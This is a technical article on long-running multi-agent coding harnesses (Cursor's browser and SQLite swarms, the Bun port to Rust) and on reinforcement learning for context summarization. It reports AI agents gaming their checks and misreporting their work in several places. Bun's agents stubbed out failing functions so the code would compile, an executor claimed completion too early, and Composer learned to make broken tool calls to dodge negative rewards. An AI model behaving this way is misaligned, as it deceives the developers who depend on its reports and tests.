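Cursor next tried optimistic concurrency control, which has no locks, so agents don't wait for one another and a crashed agent can't leave the file locked. Agents can read the file at any time, but a write fails if the file has changed since the agent last read it. Suppose agents A and B both read version 7, and A claims a task, which creates version 8. B's claim is based on version 7, so the system rejects it, and B has to read the file again.

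This was more robust, but the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent was responsible for a hard problem from start to finish, and work continued for long periods without progress. An agent choosing its own task has some reason to prefer small changes, because rewriting the layout engine touches many files and risks more conflicts than correcting one colour value. Carlini's agents had no hierarchy either, but his tests gave them specific failures to fix.

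### A judge after every cycle

Cursor then separated the roles. In the January post, planners explore the code and create tasks, and can start sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker completes one task without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, a judge decides whether to continue. The February post describes a simpler early version in which a planner wrote the plan and handed it to an executor, the lead agent that assigned tasks to workers.

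In a hypothetical cycle, the planner finds that the browser doesn't display tables and writes a plan. The executor assigns column widths to one worker, borders to another and merged cells to a third. When they finish, the judge finds that merged cells still overlap and orders another cycle, which starts fresh.

Lin says periodic fresh starts were still necessary to combat drift and tunnel vision. For example, an agent that has planned tables for two days has a context full of tables and will probably find more work on them. A new planner has only the instructions and the current code, so it's more likely to notice that links don't work. A context reset has the same trade-off. Like Rajasekaran's evaluator, the judge is separate from the agents that did the work.

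This arrangement solved most of the coordination problems, but it was slow to react. Each cycle lasted until its slowest worker finished. If 99 workers need 20 minutes and the hundredth needs three hours, the 99 spend most of the cycle idle. If the plan was wrong, some agents kept going in the wrong direction until the next cycle.

### Why Cursor removed the judge

To avoid the waiting, Cursor removed the separate planner and let the executor plan continuously. It also removed the judge, because the agents seemed reasonably good at following instructions to completion. Agents now summarized their context when it filled up instead of starting afresh each cycle, and they rewrote their notes file rather than adding to it.

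The executor then began to sleep at random, stopped launching workers, wrote code itself and claimed to be finished too early. Lin blames the number of jobs it had, which included planning, research, checking on workers, reviewing and merging code, and judging whether the loop was done. Removing the judge may also have contributed to the early claims of completion, since the judge was there to catch them.

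The final design is a tree. A root planner is responsible for the user's whole request and writes no code. When part of the work is large enough, the planner starts a subplanner to handle it, and the subplanner can start subplanners of its own. Each worker has its own copy of the repository and has no information about the larger system. When it finishes, it writes a handoff describing what it did, any concerns, and where it deviated from the task. The harness sends this to the planner that requested the work.

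A planner still receives handoffs after it decides it is done, and can respond with new tasks. Cursor did not bring back the judge. Lin said in an interview (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*) that people cannot steer a run once it has started and can only stop it.

Cursor also dropped an integrator, an agent that checked and merged everyone's changes, because hundreds of workers had to queue for it. It also stopped requiring every commit to be correct, because a single typo could halt the system while many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. After the change, other agents usually fixed errors within a few commits, and Lin says the error rate stayed low and stable. He suggests keeping a separate "green" branch, where an agent regularly takes a snapshot of the code and repairs it before release.

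At its peak, the system ran about 2,000 agents, roughly 300 on each machine. It reached about 1,000 commits an hour, but the average over the main week was at most about 180 an hour, since the whole repository had nearly 30,000 commits at the time of the interview.

Lin thinks the prompts mattered more than the harness or the model. Planners told to "generate many tasks" produced only a few, but they became much more ambitious when asked for 20 to 100. Agents told to implement the web specifications went off to work on features that few pages use.

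### Did the browser build and run?

Cursor reported that the agents had run for close to a week and written over a million lines of code. Its post showed the browser rendering pages, but the repository had no build instructions when the post came out.

Two days later, a developer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to compile the code and got 34 errors. The developer's post, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), reports finding no commit among the last hundred that compiled cleanly. The automatic checks on GitHub were failing too. Cursor had therefore announced the project without a working version that others could check, such as a branch that passed those checks. The browser may have compiled earlier, since a hundred commits cover only about half an hour at the average pace above.

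embedding-shapes also suspected that the agents had never run the compiler. A later run, which Lin demonstrated on 22 January, did run Rust's `cargo check`, so the more likely explanation is that agents checked their own work while the shared branch kept breaking.

By 19 January, Cursor had added instructions and the browser built successfully. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026), which has the same title as Lin's post, describes running it on a Mac. Google's homepage was mostly right, but its buttons were unstyled and a huge plus sign floated near one of them. Willison's own site was legible, but one quotation mark was repeated in the wrong places. In the interview a few days later, GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN loaded slowly but were usable. JavaScript didn't work because an agent had switched it off while others were still writing the JavaScript engine.

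The browser could display real pages, but only some of its code was new. A forum comment by nindalf quotes Cursor's chief executive as saying that the rendering engine was written from scratch, including HTML parsing and a custom JavaScript engine. The same comment points to three libraries among the project's dependencies: html5ever, which parses HTML, cssparser, which parses CSS, and rquickjs, which connects Rust programs to the existing JavaScript engine QuickJS. The agents also used and modified a copy of Taffy, a library that calculates two of the main kinds of page layout.

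nindalf concludes that FastRender is Servo, an existing browser engine in Rust, "with extra steps". That goes too far. html5ever and cssparser do come from Servo, but Willison's odd rendering errors suggest that the agents hadn't simply wrapped a finished engine. Lin's explanation is that he never told the agents which libraries were off limits. One of them added QuickJS because it knew that others were still building the JavaScript engine and didn't want to wait. A later run had explicit rules about dependencies, which corrected the problem.

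Reviewers judged the code to be poor. *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) quotes Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain Servo, calling it "a tangle of spaghetti" and saying the design could never support a real web engine. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gives it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of the systems the firm sees, and 2.1 for architecture, both calculated with a tool the firm sells. The firm also estimates that writing the code by hand would take 110 person-years. This is probably too high for the agents' own work, because the firm credits them with over three million lines, and Buntz reaches 3.16 million lines of Rust only by including third-party code, test files and agents' scratch folders.

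The cost is uncertain too. Software Improvement Group repeats an estimate of 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which would cost several million dollars at list prices. The status screen in Lin's demonstration suggests that fewer tokens were used in the main week. It appears to show one machine with about 120 active agents sending 12.9 billion tokens in 46 hours. At that rate, 2,000 agents would send about 0.8 trillion tokens in a week.

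embedding-shapes then built a competing browser with one Codex agent. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that it took three days and 20,000 lines of Rust. It renders HTML and CSS using no Rust libraries, though it relies on the operating system for images and text. FastRender attempts much more than this, but for the task of displaying a simple page, a person steering one agent did well with about an eightieth of the 1.6 million lines that Willison attributes to the swarm.

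### The React migration and Cursor's view of the models

In a second experiment, agents moved Cursor's editor from Solid to React, two frameworks for building user interfaces. The migration took more than three weeks, added 266,000 lines of code and deleted 193,000. In January the result passed Cursor's automatic tests and early checks but still needed careful review.

Cursor eventually switched from Solid to React. Cursor engineer Lauren Tan confirms the move in *Cursor dumps Solid, birthday ruined*, from Bytes, a newsletter for JavaScript developers. The newsletter Import React also reported it. It isn't clear how much of the agents' January code Cursor used. The company may have merged it after review, or started again with newer models.

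Lin also reported that GPT-5.2 followed instructions, stayed focused and kept working, while Opus 4.5 tended to stop earlier and take shortcuts. GPT-5.2 was also a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, although OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1-Codex specifically for coding. These are one company's impressions, without figures, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models. The account of Opus 4.5 also seems to conflict with Rajasekaran's finding that the model had largely stopped wrapping up early. But Rajasekaran was comparing Opus 4.5 with Sonnet 4.5, and the two teams used different harnesses and prompts, so both could be right.

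### A second swarm, and a better test

In July, Cursor conceded that the browser "fell far short of polished software". Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes a rebuilt swarm and a more informative test. Agents had to write a Rust version of the SQLite database from its 835-page manual, without access to its source code, its tests or the internet. Cursor then graded the result using a test suite the agents didn't know about, with millions of queries whose answers were known.

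The new swarm still has planners and workers, but Cursor reversed some of its earlier simplifications. In January, Lin said workers could handle merge conflicts themselves, but in July he wrote that they were bad at it and usually overwrote the other agent's change or abandoned their own. A neutral agent now resolves conflicts. Other agents review the work, some seeing the worker's full transcript and some only its output. Agents record decisions in shared design documents, because planners who disagreed had kept changing the same files back and forth. When many agents keep adding to one file, the system blocks new commits to it until an agent splits the file.

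Cursor ran the old and new swarms with the same four combinations of models. After four hours, the new swarm scored between 73% and 85%, and all four of its runs later reached 100%. The old swarm scored between 11% and 77%, excluding a run with Grok 4.5 that Cursor had paused before the two-hour mark.

The swarm in that run wasted a lot of effort. It made 68,000 commits in two hours, about 70 times the new swarm's pace, and caused over 70,000 merge conflicts. One file had 7,771 conflicts involving 1,173 agents. The code included three separate packages for SQL, the language of database queries. The new swarm had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours. Lin had said in January that most of the browser's commits caused no conflicts, so how well the old design worked evidently depended a lot on the project and the model.

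Costs ranged from $1,339 to $10,565. The most expensive combination used GPT-5.5 in both roles, and its workers accounted for $9,373. The cheapest used Opus 4.8 to plan and Composer 2.5, a less expensive model, to write the code, and its workers cost $411. The difference is a good reason to divide the roles even if one model could do both, because most of the tokens go to work that a cheaper model can handle once the plan is clear.

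The hidden tests make this much stronger evidence than a browser demonstration. But Cursor ran the comparison itself, apparently with one run per combination, and changed many parts of the swarm at once. SQLite's source code is also public, so the models may have learned a lot about it in training.

### Porting Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. It also installs packages and runs tests, and Claude Code runs on it. Jarred Sumner created Bun in Zig, a language in which programmers must decide when to free memory. Mistakes in doing so had caused many leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes, but Sumner expected a rewrite to take a small team a year, during which they couldn't fix anything else.

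Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he ported all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026, using about 50 workflows in Claude Code. Each workflow was a loop that gave tasks to several agents in a fixed order. Sumner works at Anthropic, which has owned Bun since December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

Before starting, he decided to have the agents translate everything at once, because a gradual rewrite needs temporary code to connect the two languages. He also decided that the Rust should follow the Zig as closely as possible, even where a Rust programmer would write it differently, with the cleanup left for later.

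Sumner then spent three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and the discussion became a guide called `PORTING.md`. The first workflow determined how long each piece of stored data must stay in memory and saved the results in a table. He tested the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

The work went through these stages:

1. Agents translated every file without compiling anything. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts this at about two days.
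2. They divided the code into about 100 packages and removed circular dependencies between them. This revealed some 16,000 compiler errors, which the harness grouped by package and shared out among the agents.
3. They got basic commands to run, starting with the one that prints Bun's version number.
4. They worked through the failing tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.
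5. They fixed the remaining failures on each of six platforms, such as Linux on ARM processors.

In most stages, one agent wrote a change, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied their corrections. At the peak, 16 such groups, or 64 agents, worked at once. The reviewers didn't see the author's reasoning, for much the same reason that Anthropic hid the generator's traces from its evaluator.

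In one case, the code passed a block of memory to a C library, then freed it while the library still needed it. The library would have used the freed memory and freed it a second time. The code compiled because Rust's compiler can't check what a C library does with memory, but a reviewer found the mistake.

### What Sumner decided during the run

No planner agent ran the project. Sumner watched the workflows for most of the 11 days, and when something went wrong he usually had Claude change the workflow instead of fixing the code by hand.

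The first problem appeared after two minutes. The agents were all working in the same folder, and one ran `git stash`, which sets aside uncommitted changes. Another restored the changes, and then one ran a command that discards them. Giving each agent its own copy of the folder would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned these commands and later divided the agents among four copies.

Sumner had asked for all the packages to compile, and the agents began replacing functions that had compiler errors with empty stand-ins. The code then compiled, but the program was useless. The agents also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the agents stopped within a few hours.

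The main verifier was Bun's existing test suite, which is written in TypeScript and so could test the Rust version without changes. On Linux it has 60,624 tests, with almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner reports that the agents didn't skip or delete any tests, and he confirmed himself that the tests were running. This matters because he doesn't describe anything that prevented the agents from editing the tests. He also read much of the code alongside the Zig original, tried the program by hand, and merged the port on 14 May.

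The port used 5.9 billion new input tokens, 72 billion cached ones and 690 million output tokens, which would cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. He adds that the team would never have spent a year on it, so the realistic alternative was to keep fixing memory bugs in Zig. The price doesn't include his own time or the years of work spent writing the tests.

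### What the tests missed

By 8 July the team had found 19 regressions (things that worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one) and fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

For example, Zig's `assert` always evaluates the expression inside it, but Rust leaves `debug_assert!` and everything inside it out of release builds, the versions meant for users. One `debug_assert!` contained code that added a file to a list Bun uses to update a web page while a developer edits it. The updates worked in debug builds but failed for some projects in release builds.

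In another case, an agent set a limit to 64 as a placeholder and left a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real value. Nothing turned the comment into a task, and no later session supplied the value. The placeholder cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the lower limit. The progress files in earlier harnesses try to prevent this kind of handoff failure.

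The rewrite and follow-up work also fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig version. In one test, building the same project 2,000 times used 609 megabytes of memory, down from 6,745. Some of these gains came from improvements the team made after the port, though Sumner says Rust's automatic cleanup made them easier.

Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June. Willison (2026) confirmed this on 19 July, and noted that Bun 1.4.0, the first version in Rust, was still only a preview. So the 19 regressions are the ones Bun's team knew about before a general release, and wider use will probably reveal others.

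### Why a port is easier to divide and check

| | FastRender | SQLite, new swarm | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Web standards | The manual | A working program and its tests |
| Who divided the work | Planner agents | Planner agents | Workflows, using lists of files, errors and failing tests |
| Checks during the run | Compiler, screenshots | Compiler, reviewers | Compiler, reviewers, existing tests |
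| Check at the end | People looking at pages | Hidden test queries and a manual review | The same tests on six platforms |

Most of Cursor's difficulties were in deciding what to do next and who should do it. Bun's agents seldom had to decide this, because the old program determined the work: 1,448 files to translate, then 16,000 errors to fix, then 972 test files to repair. Each list shrank as the agents worked, and the stage ended when the list was empty. An open-ended build has no such list, so a planner has to create one and can always add to it.

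Agents can also resolve disagreements about what a function should do by reading the old Zig version, whereas two planners designing a browser may both have reasonable answers. However, a faithful port copies old mistakes. Bun's agents reproduced an error in the Zig code that reached one position past the end of a list, and the lower limit on file names then exposed it.

A browser project does have some reference to work from. Lin's agents had the official web standards in their repository and compared screenshots with sample images, and Willison had predicted that existing conformance tests would make it much easier to build a browser with AI. But a matching screenshot is a weaker check than 1.4 million exact checks, and it doesn't show how to structure the code.

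Other ports have gone well too. Anthropic's guide to large code migrations reports that individual developers there moved ten packages, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines, to new languages within a month. Anthropic is describing successful uses of its own product, so the guide doesn't show how often such ports fail.

FastRender and Bun also differ in too many ways to prove the point by themselves. Bun's agents used a much newer model, and an engineer corrected their process every day, while Cursor let its agents run without steering. A fairer comparison is between Cursor's two experiments in January. The move to React started with a working program and an existing test suite, and it passed those tests before Cursor announced it. The browser, announced in the same post, didn't compile for the first outsider who tried it.

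## Models trained to continue across context windows

The harnesses covered so far leave the model unchanged and use prompts to make it write summaries, notes and handoffs. Some developers now train models to do this. During training, the model works until its context is nearly full, writes a summary and continues from it, and its reward depends on the outcome of the whole task.

OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes its coding model as the company's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" through compaction. OpenAI reports that in internal tests the model worked on a task for more than 24 hours. It scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs and feature requests from open-source projects, compared with 73.7% for its predecessor. But OpenAI ran the new model at a higher reasoning effort and had changed other parts of its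 training, so the difference doesn't show what training through compaction added. The announcement doesn't explain what the training rewarded.

### How Cursor trained Composer

Cursor trained its coding model Composer 1.5 to summarize its own work whenever the context ran out during training. *Training Composer for longer horizons*, a Cursor post by Cassano and Rush dated 17 March 2026, explains the procedure. Composer works until it reaches a fixed number of tokens, and the harness then inserts a request for a summary. Composer reasons about what to keep, writes the summary and continues from it. The harness also adds state such as the plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries. When the attempt ends, the training applies the final reward to every token Composer wrote, including the summaries. If a summary omits the name of a crucial file and the attempt fails as a result,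 the training makes similar summaries less likely.

Cassano and Rush compared this with a carefully tuned prompt for ordinary compaction, which was thousands of tokens long and produced summaries averaging over 5,000 tokens. The trained model needed little more than "Please summarize the conversation" and wrote summaries of about 1,000 tokens. On CursorBench, the company's internal coding benchmark, the trained model's summaries caused half as much error as ordinary compaction, whether the context was compacted at 40,000 or 80,000 tokens.

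One published summary comes from an early version of Composer 2, which took 170 turns to get the game Doom running on a simulated processor. The summary compressed more than 100,000 tokens into about 1,000. It listed the finished parts, the errors already fixed and the main open problem: the game still hadn't drawn a frame. It ended with suggestions for "the next assistant", although the same session was continuing. It also recorded that the agent had rewritten part of the simulator, which the user had supplied, and that one of these changes could hide bugs. Without that note, the agent might later have trusted the simulator despite having made it less reliable.

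According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor trains the model in the same harness that its users run. The reward covers more than correct code. It includes coding style and communication, and it penalizes habits such as leaving items on a to-do list unfinished. A separate penalty depends on effort x, a weighted combination of tokens, tool calls and turns:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^{1−q} − 1) / (k(1 − q))

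The constants k and q determine the shape of the penalty curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, an effort of x = 3 gives a penalty of 2 and x = 15 gives a penalty of 6, so five times the effort triples the penalty. This lets the model put more effort into long tasks while discouraging waste on short ones. Cursor calculates x over a whole attempt, which may include several summaries, so an agent that has to reread files because of a poor summary presumably loses reward for the extra work.

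Composer 2.5 followed the same training recipe, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

### One attempt in three segments

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, describe a similar method in enough detail to follow every step. They also report that it became part of the training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. Each training attempt, called a rollout, goes as follows:

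1. The agent starts with its instructions and a coding task. The harness appends every action and its result to the context.
2. When fewer than 10,240 tokens of space remain, the harness adds a fixed instruction to summarize. It asks for the goal, completed actions, important observations, unresolved errors, the current state and likely next steps. The model being trained writes the summary itself.
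3. The harness builds a new context from the system prompt, the summary and normally the two most recent turns, which it copies word for word.
4. The agent continues working. The harness can compact up to three times in one rollout.
5. At the end, the rollout receives a reward R for whether the solution is correct. Every segment gets this same R.

A segment is either a stretch of work or a summary, so a rollout with one compaction has three segments, two stretches of work and the summary between them. Li and colleagues don't score summaries separately because a hand-designed measure of summary quality might not reflect which details the agent needs later.

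The training then adjusts the probability of each token the model wrote. It minimizes

L = −(1/|M|) · Σ min(ρ·Â, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Â)

where the sum covers M, the set of all the model's tokens in a batch, in both work and summaries. Â is the token's advantage, which estimates how much better the result was than expected. ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Lowering L raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and reduces that of tokens with a negative one. The clipping removes the incentive to move ρ further than ε from 1, which keeps each update small. This is a standard method called proximal policy optimization (PPO).

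To calculate the advantage, a second model called the critic predicts the eventual reward from the current context. Within a segment, the usual formula gives less weight to a reward the further away it is, multiplying by γλ for every token in between. (γ is the discount factor from the definition of return, and λ controls how far the calculation relies on actual results instead of the critic's predictions.) Li and colleagues train each segment separately, so the final reward appears at the end of every segment, as if the task had finished there. They correct for this with

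Â = (γλ)^N · A

where A is the advantage calculated within the segment and N is the number of tokens the model wrote in all later segments.

Suppose an agent has to repair a date parser. In the first segment it writes 20,000 tokens, finds the faulty function and tries a fix that fails. It then writes a 1,000-token summary that records the function's location and the failed fix. In the third segment it writes 9,000 tokens and finds a fix that passes the tests, so R = 1. With an invented value of 0.9999 for γλ, the final reward has these weights:

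| Segment | Tokens written | Tokens in later segments | Weight at its last token, uncorrected | Weight at its last token, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 20,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Summary | 1,000 | 9,000 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Work | 9,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without the correction, the last step before the summary would get as much credit as the step that solved the task. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is an approximation. It shrinks the whole advantage of an early segment, including what the critic learned from the next step, which an exact calculation would leave at full weight. In their experiments γ is 1, so a late success counts as much as an early one, and only λ reduces the weight of distant results.

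Dividing by |M| also matters because it counts every token equally. If the training averaged over segments instead, the summary would count for a third of the total, and each of its tokens would have 20 times the influence of a token in the first segment. Rollouts with more compactions would also count more.

### What the training improved

Li and colleagues trained two open models, GLM-4.7-Flash with a limit of 64,000 tokens and GLM-4.5-Air with 80,000. They tested them on 200 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each version solved with compaction switched on.

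| Training | Flash, SWE-bench | Flash, Terminal-Bench | Air, SWE-bench | Air, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| With compaction, but summaries not trained | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| With compaction, summaries trained | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

The full method improves on the starting models by 4.9 to 6.7 points. The second row is a fairer baseline because any reinforcement learning on coding tasks may help, and the gains over it range from 2.6 to 7.8 points. That row also shows harness builders that compaction can make a trained model worse. Ordinary training raised Flash's SWE-bench score from 47.3 to 52.5 in a single window, but the score fell to 48.2 when the team turned compaction on.

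Training the summaries themselves added less than two points on SWE-bench, or about four of the 200 tasks. The effect was larger on Terminal-Bench. The figures are averages over three evaluations of each trained model, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the team repeated the training.

A better summarizer can also help without training. When Li and colleagues kept Flash as the agent but had Qwen3.5-27B write the summaries, Flash solved 55.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, almost as many as with the full training. With training, though, the developer doesn't need to run a second model.

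Two technical choices mattered. Averaging over segments instead of tokens lowered Air's scores to 60.0 and 21.3, about the same as before training. Removing the correction for later segments gave scores of 63.0 and 22.5.

The team also trained Air with a 160,000-token window and no compaction. Tested in that window, it scored 64.0 on SWE-bench and 22.1 on Terminal-Bench, below the model trained with compaction. The comparison is unequal because an agent with three compactions can use up to four 80,000-token windows, or 320,000 tokens in total. In a single 160,000-token window, the model trained with compaction scored 61.8 on SWE-bench, so its advantage on that benchmark depended on using compaction.

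These tasks are also much shorter than the projects in the previous sections. Flash averaged only about one compaction per SWE-bench task, so the study provides little evidence of how well an agent does after fifty summaries. The Composer 2 report puts the median correct solution in SWE-bench Verified and a related benchmark at 7 to 10 changed lines, compared with 181 in CursorBench. It also says that OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results after finding that leading models could reproduce solutions from memory. Memorization should affect comparisons between versions of the same model less than comparisons between different models.

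There is some evidence that models can use more rounds of summarization than they had in training. In *Beyond the Context Window*, Lu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained agents on complex search tasks and found that raising the limit on rounds in testing above the training limit improved performance further.

### A more direct signal for summaries

A single reward for the whole rollout is a noisy measure of a summary's quality. The reward can be low after a good summary because the agent later made an unrelated mistake, or high after a bad one because the agent happened to find the missing information again. Training has to average out this noise over many rollouts, and longer chains have more of it.

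Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, add a signal that doesn't depend on the final result. They reason that an agent should behave much the same after reading a good summary as it would with the full history. After each compaction, they take the text the agent wrote next and calculate how likely the same model finds each token in two contexts, one with the summary and one with the original history. The difference, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence and added up until the next compaction or the end of the task, is the summary's distortion D. The training then maximizes

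J = E[R] − w·E[D]

where w sets how much distortion counts relative to success. In the date-parser example, suppose the summary omits the failed fix. The agent tries it again, but the model with the full history considers this very unlikely. D rises sharply at that point, so the summary loses reward even if the agent eventually passes the tests. The training also pushes the agent's actions after the cut towards what the model would have done with the full history.

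With a 32,000-token limit, the small model Qwen3.5-4B solved 4.3 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified when trained this way than when trained on task reward alone. The gain was 4.6 points on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the BrowseComp search test with a fixed collection of documents. Jiang and colleagues found a clearer advantage with a 16,000-token limit, where the agent has to compact more often.

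The method needs no extra rollouts, but the model has to process the old history and the new text together, and their combined length may be nearly twice the working limit. It also treats the model's behaviour with the full history as the standard, although models can perform worse as their context fills up. A summary that helped the agent drop a bad idea would count as distortion, and only the task reward would reinforce it.

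Another approach lets the agent decide when to cut its context. Compaction cuts whenever space runs out, possibly in the middle of a difficult step. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the agent can open a branch for a subtask, such as finding where the project parses dates, which may involve reading thirty files. When the agent closes the branch, everything in it disappears from the context except a short message with the answer.

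They found that a reward for the final result wasn't enough to teach this. Agents filled the main thread with long tool outputs, or stayed in a branch after finishing its subtask. The training therefore adds penalties. For example, most of the main thread's tokens get −1 once the thread takes up over half the context limit, and all tokens in a branch get −0.2 if the branch strays from its subtask. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judges whether a branch has strayed.

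| Agent, all after reinforcement learning | Context limit | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 327,000 | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summaries | 32,000 | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folding, ordinary reward | 32,000 | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folding, with penalties | 32,000 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

All four versions use the same 36-billion-parameter model. The penalties contributed more than the switch from summaries to folding did. On the coding tasks, the final folding agent solved only three more tasks out of 500 than the agent that kept the full history, but it used a tenth of the context.

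*FoldAct* (2025) makes the strongest objection to using ordinary reinforcement learning for summaries. It argues that a model's summaries determine what it sees later, so the inputs keep changing as it learns, which violates a core assumption of the theory. This seems overstated. If the state is whatever the context currently contains, writing a summary is just an action that leads to a new state, and Lu and colleagues derive a training rule for standard software on a similar basis. The practical problem may still be serious, because a small change in how the model summarizes can alter everything it reads afterwards.

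Summaries can also do harm when a task doesn't need them. *Agent-R1* (2025) compared three kinds of context with a small model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Dropping the oldest text worked best, and summaries written by a model did poorly. The paper warns against generalizing from this result, and school problems rarely need a long history. *ECHO* (2026) keeps separate notes on earlier turns instead of a single running summary. It selects up to eight notes when it rebuilds the context, and uses the selection to assign credit to those turns.

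*Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) instead leaves the agent unchanged and trains a separate model to manage its context. That could suit a developer who uses a commercial model and can't train it.

### Training the orchestrator and freezing the workers

Cursor's browser project used prompts to divide the work between planners and workers, while Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, trained a model to divide work. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes an orchestrator that creates subagents for parts of a task and runs them in parallel. Training updates only the orchestrator. Moonshot freezes the subagents' weights and leaves their text out of the update, so training treats a subagent's answer like the output of a tool.

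The reason is again credit assignment. If ten subagents contribute to a correct answer, some of them may still have made mistakes, and a wrong answer doesn't mean that all ten failed. Training all ten on the shared result would reward or punish many of them wrongly. Training would also be unstable, because the orchestrator would be learning to manage subagents that kept changing. Sun and colleagues made the opposite choice for folding, training both the main thread and its branches, which resemble subagents that run one at a time. Neither team compared the two choices on the same task.

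Besides the final answer, Moonshot rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents in parallel, because it otherwise tends to do everything in sequence. The orchestrator could exploit this reward by starting many pointless subagents, so Moonshot also measures the critical path, the longest chain of steps that have to happen one after another. If three parallel subagents need 4, 6 and 12 steps, they take 22 steps in total, but the critical path is 12. Splitting the 12-step job into two parallel halves shortens the path to 6, whereas adding a fourth subagent with 2 unnecessary steps doesn't change it. According to the post on Kimi's website, creating more subtasks helps under this measure only if it shortens the path. Both the reward and the amount of parallel work rose during training.

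*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found no other company in its sample that had publicly disclosed training an orchestrator this way. It lists up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps for K2.5, and up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6. The K2.6 figures come from product material, and the survey treats them as claims about use, not about training. OpenAI's Codex can also run several agents in parallel, but the survey lists no public training objective for this. Cursor built Composer 2 on K2.5 but in March still described training for multi-agent coordination as a goal.

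### Training across sessions is a different problem

In all the compaction methods above, the harness puts the summary directly into the next context and the same attempt continues. After a context reset, as in a Ralph loop or Anthropic's November harness, the new session has to recover the state of the work from files. Training a model to do this would have to reward a wider range of behaviour than training it for compaction.

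| | Compaction in one session | Resets with files |
|---|---|---|
| What the next stretch starts from | A summary and usually some recent turns | A prompt, and whatever files the agent opens |
| What needs credit | The work and the summaries | The work, notes, commits, tests and task lists |
| When the reward would arrive | At the end of one attempt | Possibly many sessions later |

The algorithm itself could handle resets. Sessions would replace segments, and the final reward would go to all the tokens in them, including those in the progress file. The main obstacle is probably time, since a run of 100 sessions at ten minutes each takes almost 17 hours and produces one reward. Li and colleagues already chose a method that needs only one rollout per task, partly because waiting for the slowest of several rollouts left the data out of date.

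Training through compaction may still teach some of the same habits. A coding agent's files survive compaction, so training also rewards it for writing notes to disk that help later in the rollout. A model could therefore become good at using progress files without any reward that spans two sessions. Anthropic reports that its latest models are skilled with project files, but this doesn't show how it trained them.

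For most deployed models, it's unknown whether a reward ever spans separate sessions. OpenAI's figures of 24 hours and "millions of tokens" describe how long GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can work, but the training attempts may have been much shorter. OpenAI hasn't said how many compactions those attempts included or whether the summaries earned reward. Cursor says that a reward covers the whole chain of summaries, but doesn't say how long the chains usually are.

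Cursor also trains on real use, which makes it harder to tell where an attempt starts and ends. According to daily.dev's summary of a Cursor post, the company turns users' reactions into rewards and releases a new version of Composer every five hours. After this training, agents' edits survived more often and users sent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Both signals can arrive after the agent has finished its reply, and the summary doesn't specify how much of the earlier work gets credit. What the reward covers affects behaviour, since models learned to make broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards. Longer tasks were still only planned. With a new version every five hours, a project lasting several days would span many versions of the model, and a reward at the end would have to train a version that hadn't done most of the work.

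## Experiments that hold the model fixed and change the harness

Most of the evidence so far comes from people demonstrating harnesses they built themselves. When Anthropic removed components, it sometimes changed the model too, and the survey of loops on GitHub counted them but didn't measure whether they help. A controlled comparison gives the same model the same tasks under two harnesses, and several such studies appeared in 2026. Most use tasks far shorter than building a compiler or a browser, but they have fixed tests and enough runs to estimate how much the results vary by chance.

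### A transcript that stops when it is full

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compares two configurations of a harness called Yuj. In the control, the model receives the whole conversation on every call, and the run ends when the conversation no longer fits in the context window, even if the patch is unfinished.

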